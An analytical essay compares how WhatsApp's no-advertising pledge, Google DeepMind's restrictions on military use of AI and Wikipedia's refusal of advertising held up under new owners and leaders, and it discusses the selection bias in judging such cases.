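Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched the messaging app WhatsApp in 2009 after leaving Yahoo. They resisted advertising and charged users $1 a year after a free first year (Fortune, 2025). Koum kept a note from Acton on his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) reprints the statement Koum wrote in 2012 to explain the policy to users.

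Facebook, which earned nearly all its money from advertising, agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. The app then had 450 million users, according to TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads*. If every user had paid $1 a year, subscriptions would have taken 42 years to bring in the purchase price. The price was therefore a reason to doubt that Facebook would be satisfied with subscriptions, although it may have expected many more users or wanted to keep the app away from a rival.

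The privacy organisation EPIC (2014) urged the US Federal Trade Commission to block Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp because Facebook incorporates user data from the companies it buys. Koum replied that he deeply valued private communication and that the matter was "very personal" to him. The Scientific American blog post *Do Words Match Deeds for WhatsApp CEO?* noted that Facebook relied heavily on ads, games and gimmicks. EPIC had the better argument, because Koum was describing his own values and would soon lose the final say over WhatsApp.

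WhatsApp's users had no practical way to hold the company to its refusal to carry advertising. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that a clause in the founders' contract let him and Koum claim all their remaining shares at once if Facebook started making money from the app without their consent. The clause would have compensated them, but it would not have stopped the advertising.

In January 2016, WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee. The company said that collecting a dollar from so many people had become too difficult because many had no bank card (Fortune, 2016). This explanation was plausible, but dropping the fee also removed the founders' alternative to advertising. That August, WhatsApp published new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. Griffin (2016), in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*, contrasted the decision with Koum's statement from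 four years earlier.

The new terms also showed that Facebook had made a false statement to the European Commission in 2014, when it said it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for misleading or incorrect information*, the Commission found that this was possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it. The finding makes it more likely that Facebook's goal had always differed from its stated one, though it doesn't prove that Facebook already planned to link the accounts.

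The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) announced a penalty for misleading the regulator, not for breaking a promise to users. The fine was less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. Agence Europe reported that it was about half the maximum, and that the Commission did not reconsider its approval of the merger, which had also rested on other factors.

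Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018. Acton told Forbes that he had clashed with Facebook's leaders over how to make money from WhatsApp, and that he gave up about $850 million in shares by leaving early. This is strong evidence that he meant what he had said about advertising, although the loss affected him less than the sum suggests because he was already a billionaire. But he had also agreed to the sale, and later said, "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit."

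WhatsApp introduced advertising in June 2025, in the part of the app that shows disappearing photos and videos. Facebook had announced a similar plan in 2018 and shelved it in 2020, so the founders' departure did not lead to advertising straight away. Siegler noticed that Koum's 2012 statement was still on the company's blog, and thought the company was at least breaking with the spirit of WhatsApp's early years. But when Koum announced the sale in 2014, he promised only that no ads would interrupt users' communication. The new ads did not appear in private conversations, so on a narrow reading the company has kept that promise.

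### DeepMind, Google and military work

DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, agreed to sell itself to Google in 2014. Turner (2026) quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, as saying that the agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Google also promised to set up an ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind but took no part in the negotiations, told the Oxford Martin School that as far as he knew Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board.

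If Tallinn was right, DeepMind's founders gave up money to get these terms, which is good evidence that they wanted them. The terms are much weaker evidence of what Google wanted, since AI had few military uses in 2014 and Google would have given up little at first by making the promise.

The terms were also hard to enforce, because neither side published the agreement and after the sale DeepMind belonged to the company that had made the promise. Hassabis later tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused, according to Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement.

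Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, then decided to build "real trust" and have a say in decisions. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher and a critic of the company, points out that Hassabis reached this view only after Pichai had refused him those safeguards. He may have learned that boards are unreliable, or come to prefer the only option he had left.

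Google made a separate commitment in 2018 under pressure from its staff. It was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in which it said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

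This pledge had some effect. *Why I left Google DeepMind* notes that Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. But the pledge did not exclude military customers, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, according to The Next Web. The terms of DeepMind's sale to Google, as Hassabis described them, were stricter than the pledge. Perrigo (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

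On 4 February 2025, Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying "We're the same people who we were yesterday". He said the change was in how widely available AI models had become. He told Perrigo that the world had also become more dangerous and that "Nothing's changed about our principles", meaning that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

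Turner argues that Hassabis could not remove the prohibitions without changing the principles. Hassabis has a partial defence, because the 2018 rule about weighing benefits against harms survived. But the prohibitions had settled in advance how Google would apply the rule to weapons. Without them, the company can decide each case when there is a contract to win.

Observers can also check Hassabis's explanation against Google's later conduct. He told Perrigo that Google's specialised work for governments would be in areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Turner says that the contract's language on ethical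 limits is not binding. These terms are much broader than Hassabis's explanation suggested. However, Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review.

People close to the negotiations made opposite predictions about the deal. In March 2026, senior managers told Turner that Google would never accept such terms. He wrote a memo explaining why it probably would, citing its government contracts, its exposure to monopoly cases, its record of complying in less important disputes and its vague new principles. Some American officials worried that Google would sign and then withdraw, as it had in 2018. Google did sign, as Turner had predicted from the pressures it faced. The managers had based their prediction on what its leaders cared about.

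Fortune (2026) examines why staff protest, which had been effective in 2018, failed this time. One reason is that fewer people protested. About 5% of employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the 2018 petition, while the roughly 600 who signed a letter in April 2026 were about 0.3% of a much larger workforce. The comparison is imperfect because the second letter had little time to circulate. Another reason is that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would have given them the work. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

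A change of leader can't explain why Google abandoned its weapons pledge. Pichai ran the company both when it made the pledge and when it removed it, and Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive only in August 2026, months after the Pentagon deal. The evidence best fits the explanation that Google faced new constraints, namely stronger competition and a government prepared to punish refusal. It also fits the explanation that Google's leaders only ever saw the pledge as a way to calm their staff. Internal records from 2018 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

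The 2014 terms are a slightly different case, because Larry Page was Google's chief executive when it bought DeepMind. Pichai may have felt less bound by anything Page promised Hassabis in person.

Some of the people most likely to defend the old commitments have since left. Turner resigned in June 2026 without another job lined up. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Other staff in London are trying to form a union, which would give them a way to bargain without resigning.

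### Wikipedia and advertising

At the start of 2002, Wikipedia had little more than 20,000 articles and no foundation to run it. It belonged to Bomis, a web company that Jimmy Wales had co-founded and that made its money from advertising. That February, Larry Sanger, who managed the project, mentioned that Bomis might soon sell advertisements on Wikipedia. Many of the Spanish edition's contributors objected. They copied its articles to a server at the University of Seville and continued there as the *Enciclopedia Libre*. Wikipedia's licence allowed anyone to copy and change the text if they kept it under the same terms.

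Later that year, Wales said that Wikipedia would not carry advertising, and the site moved from a .com address to a .org one. In 2003, he set up the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that has owned the site since.

It is uncertain whether the Spanish split caused this. *'Good luck with your WikiPAIDia'* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011) is an interview in which Edgar Enyedy, one of the leaders of the split, discusses its influence.

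Nathaniel Tkacz, who studied Wikipedia, conducted the interview. The Signpost's *In the news* (2011) reported that it started an argument between Sanger and Wales about the project's early stance on advertising. Enyedy, Sanger and Wales all had reputations to protect and were recalling events from nine years earlier. Sanger's message from 2002 is better evidence that advertising was a real possibility, because he wrote it before anyone had a reason to deny it. The timing fits Enyedy's account, but online advertising was also in a slump after the dot-com crash, so Bomis had less to gain from advertising than usual.

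The refusal has since outlasted several chief executives of the foundation, including Sue Gardner, Lila Tretikov, Katherine Maher and Maryana Iskander. The foundation's board could change the policy, and no outsider could easily sue to enforce it. But volunteers watch for small departures from it. In 2006, some protested when a fundraising banner carried the logo of Virgin Unite, a charity that was matching donations. Volunteers and employees can also put pressure on a leader. Tretikov resigned in 2016 after both groups objected to her secrecy about a planned search project.

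Small donors give the foundation another reason to refuse advertising. About eight million people a year have donated recently, and the average gift is about $11. No single donor can demand a change of policy, but they respond to the same appeals, which present Wikipedia as an ad-free site that depends on its readers. If it started selling ads, many might stop giving at the same time.

Donations have also grown enough for the foundation to build large reserves, so since 2003 it has not had to choose between advertising and closing the site. Wikipedia's refusal to carry advertising has lasted through changes of leader, but the record does not show whether it would last through a serious shortage of money.

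Wikipedia has never had a commercial buyer, but a similar site has. Internet Brands bought Wikitravel, a travel guide written by volunteers, in 2006 and later put advertising on it. Many contributors copied the articles and left, and in 2013 the Wikimedia Foundation launched their version as Wikivoyage. The contributors' right to copy the content did not stop the new owner from selling advertising, but it let them continue the project without ads under another name.

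### What the lasting commitment had in common with the others

| | WhatsApp | DeepMind and Google | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No advertising | No military use (2014 sale terms); no AI for weapons (2018) | No advertising |
| Who could enforce it | The founders, but only by claiming their shares | Unclear for the sale terms; staff, by protesting or leaving, for the pledge | Volunteers and donors, by leaving |
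| What changed | The owner in 2014, then the founders' departure in 2017–2018 | The owner in 2014, then competition and politics | Several chief executives |
| What observers predicted | EPIC expected Facebook to use the data | Turner expected Google to sign; managers did not | Spanish volunteers expected advertising |
| What happened | Data sharing in 2016 and advertising in 2025 | Google removed the pledge in 2025 and signed a classified deal in 2026 | Still no advertising |

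The founders' sincerity does not explain why only one of these commitments lasted. Acton gave up a fortune over advertising, and DeepMind's founders apparently accepted a lower price to get their terms, but their commitments did not last. Wikipedia's did, even though Wales owned part of a company that had considered selling advertising on the site.

A more promising difference between these organisations is how much each would lose by breaking its word. In an invented example, advertising would earn Wikipedia $200 million a year, but would cost it $150 million in donations and another $80 million to replace the work of volunteers who left. Wikipedia would be $30 million worse off, so even a chief executive who cared only about money would have a reason not to run advertising. WhatsApp had no donors to lose, and its users found it hard to leave because their friends and relatives were on the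 app. Google's engineers could leave, but they could not take its models or customers with them.

Nonprofit ownership may also have helped Wikipedia, since nobody could sell the site and keep the proceeds. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Duggan found that California's nonprofit hospitals pursued profitable patients as eagerly as for-profit ones did, and OpenAI also began as a nonprofit.

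### What three chosen cases cannot prove

Three cases can suggest an explanation but not test it. Wikipedia differs from the other two in its legal form, funding, licence and reliance on volunteers, and any of these could explain the result. To separate their effects, an observer would need organisations that have some of these features and lack others, as Wikitravel did.

The outcomes also depend on when someone checks. A study that followed WhatsApp for ten years after its sale would have found that it still refused advertising, although it later accepted it. Wikipedia still refuses advertising, but that could also change.

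These cases also can't show how often a new owner or leader breaks a commitment, because journalists have more reason to write about broken commitments than kept ones. Suppose 1,000 companies each make a public commitment and 300 break theirs within ten years. If the press covers 20% of the broken commitments and 2% of the kept ones, readers will see 60 broken and 14 kept. They might conclude that 81% of companies break their commitments, when the true figure is 30%.

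Companies' own reports, as with the emissions targets, have the opposite bias to famous cases, so someone who relies on them will tend to be too trusting rather than too suspicious.

The same bias affects predictions. EPIC's warning about WhatsApp is well known because it came true, but an organisation that objects to many mergers will sometimes be right by chance. A fair assessment of EPIC's judgement would also count its mistaken warnings.

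Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing their cases before they know the outcomes. They could list every technology company bought in a given year whose founders had made a public commitment, copy the exact wording, and check each year whether the new owner was still keeping the commitment. The list would include companies that nobody writes about, and those that closed before anyone could test their promises.
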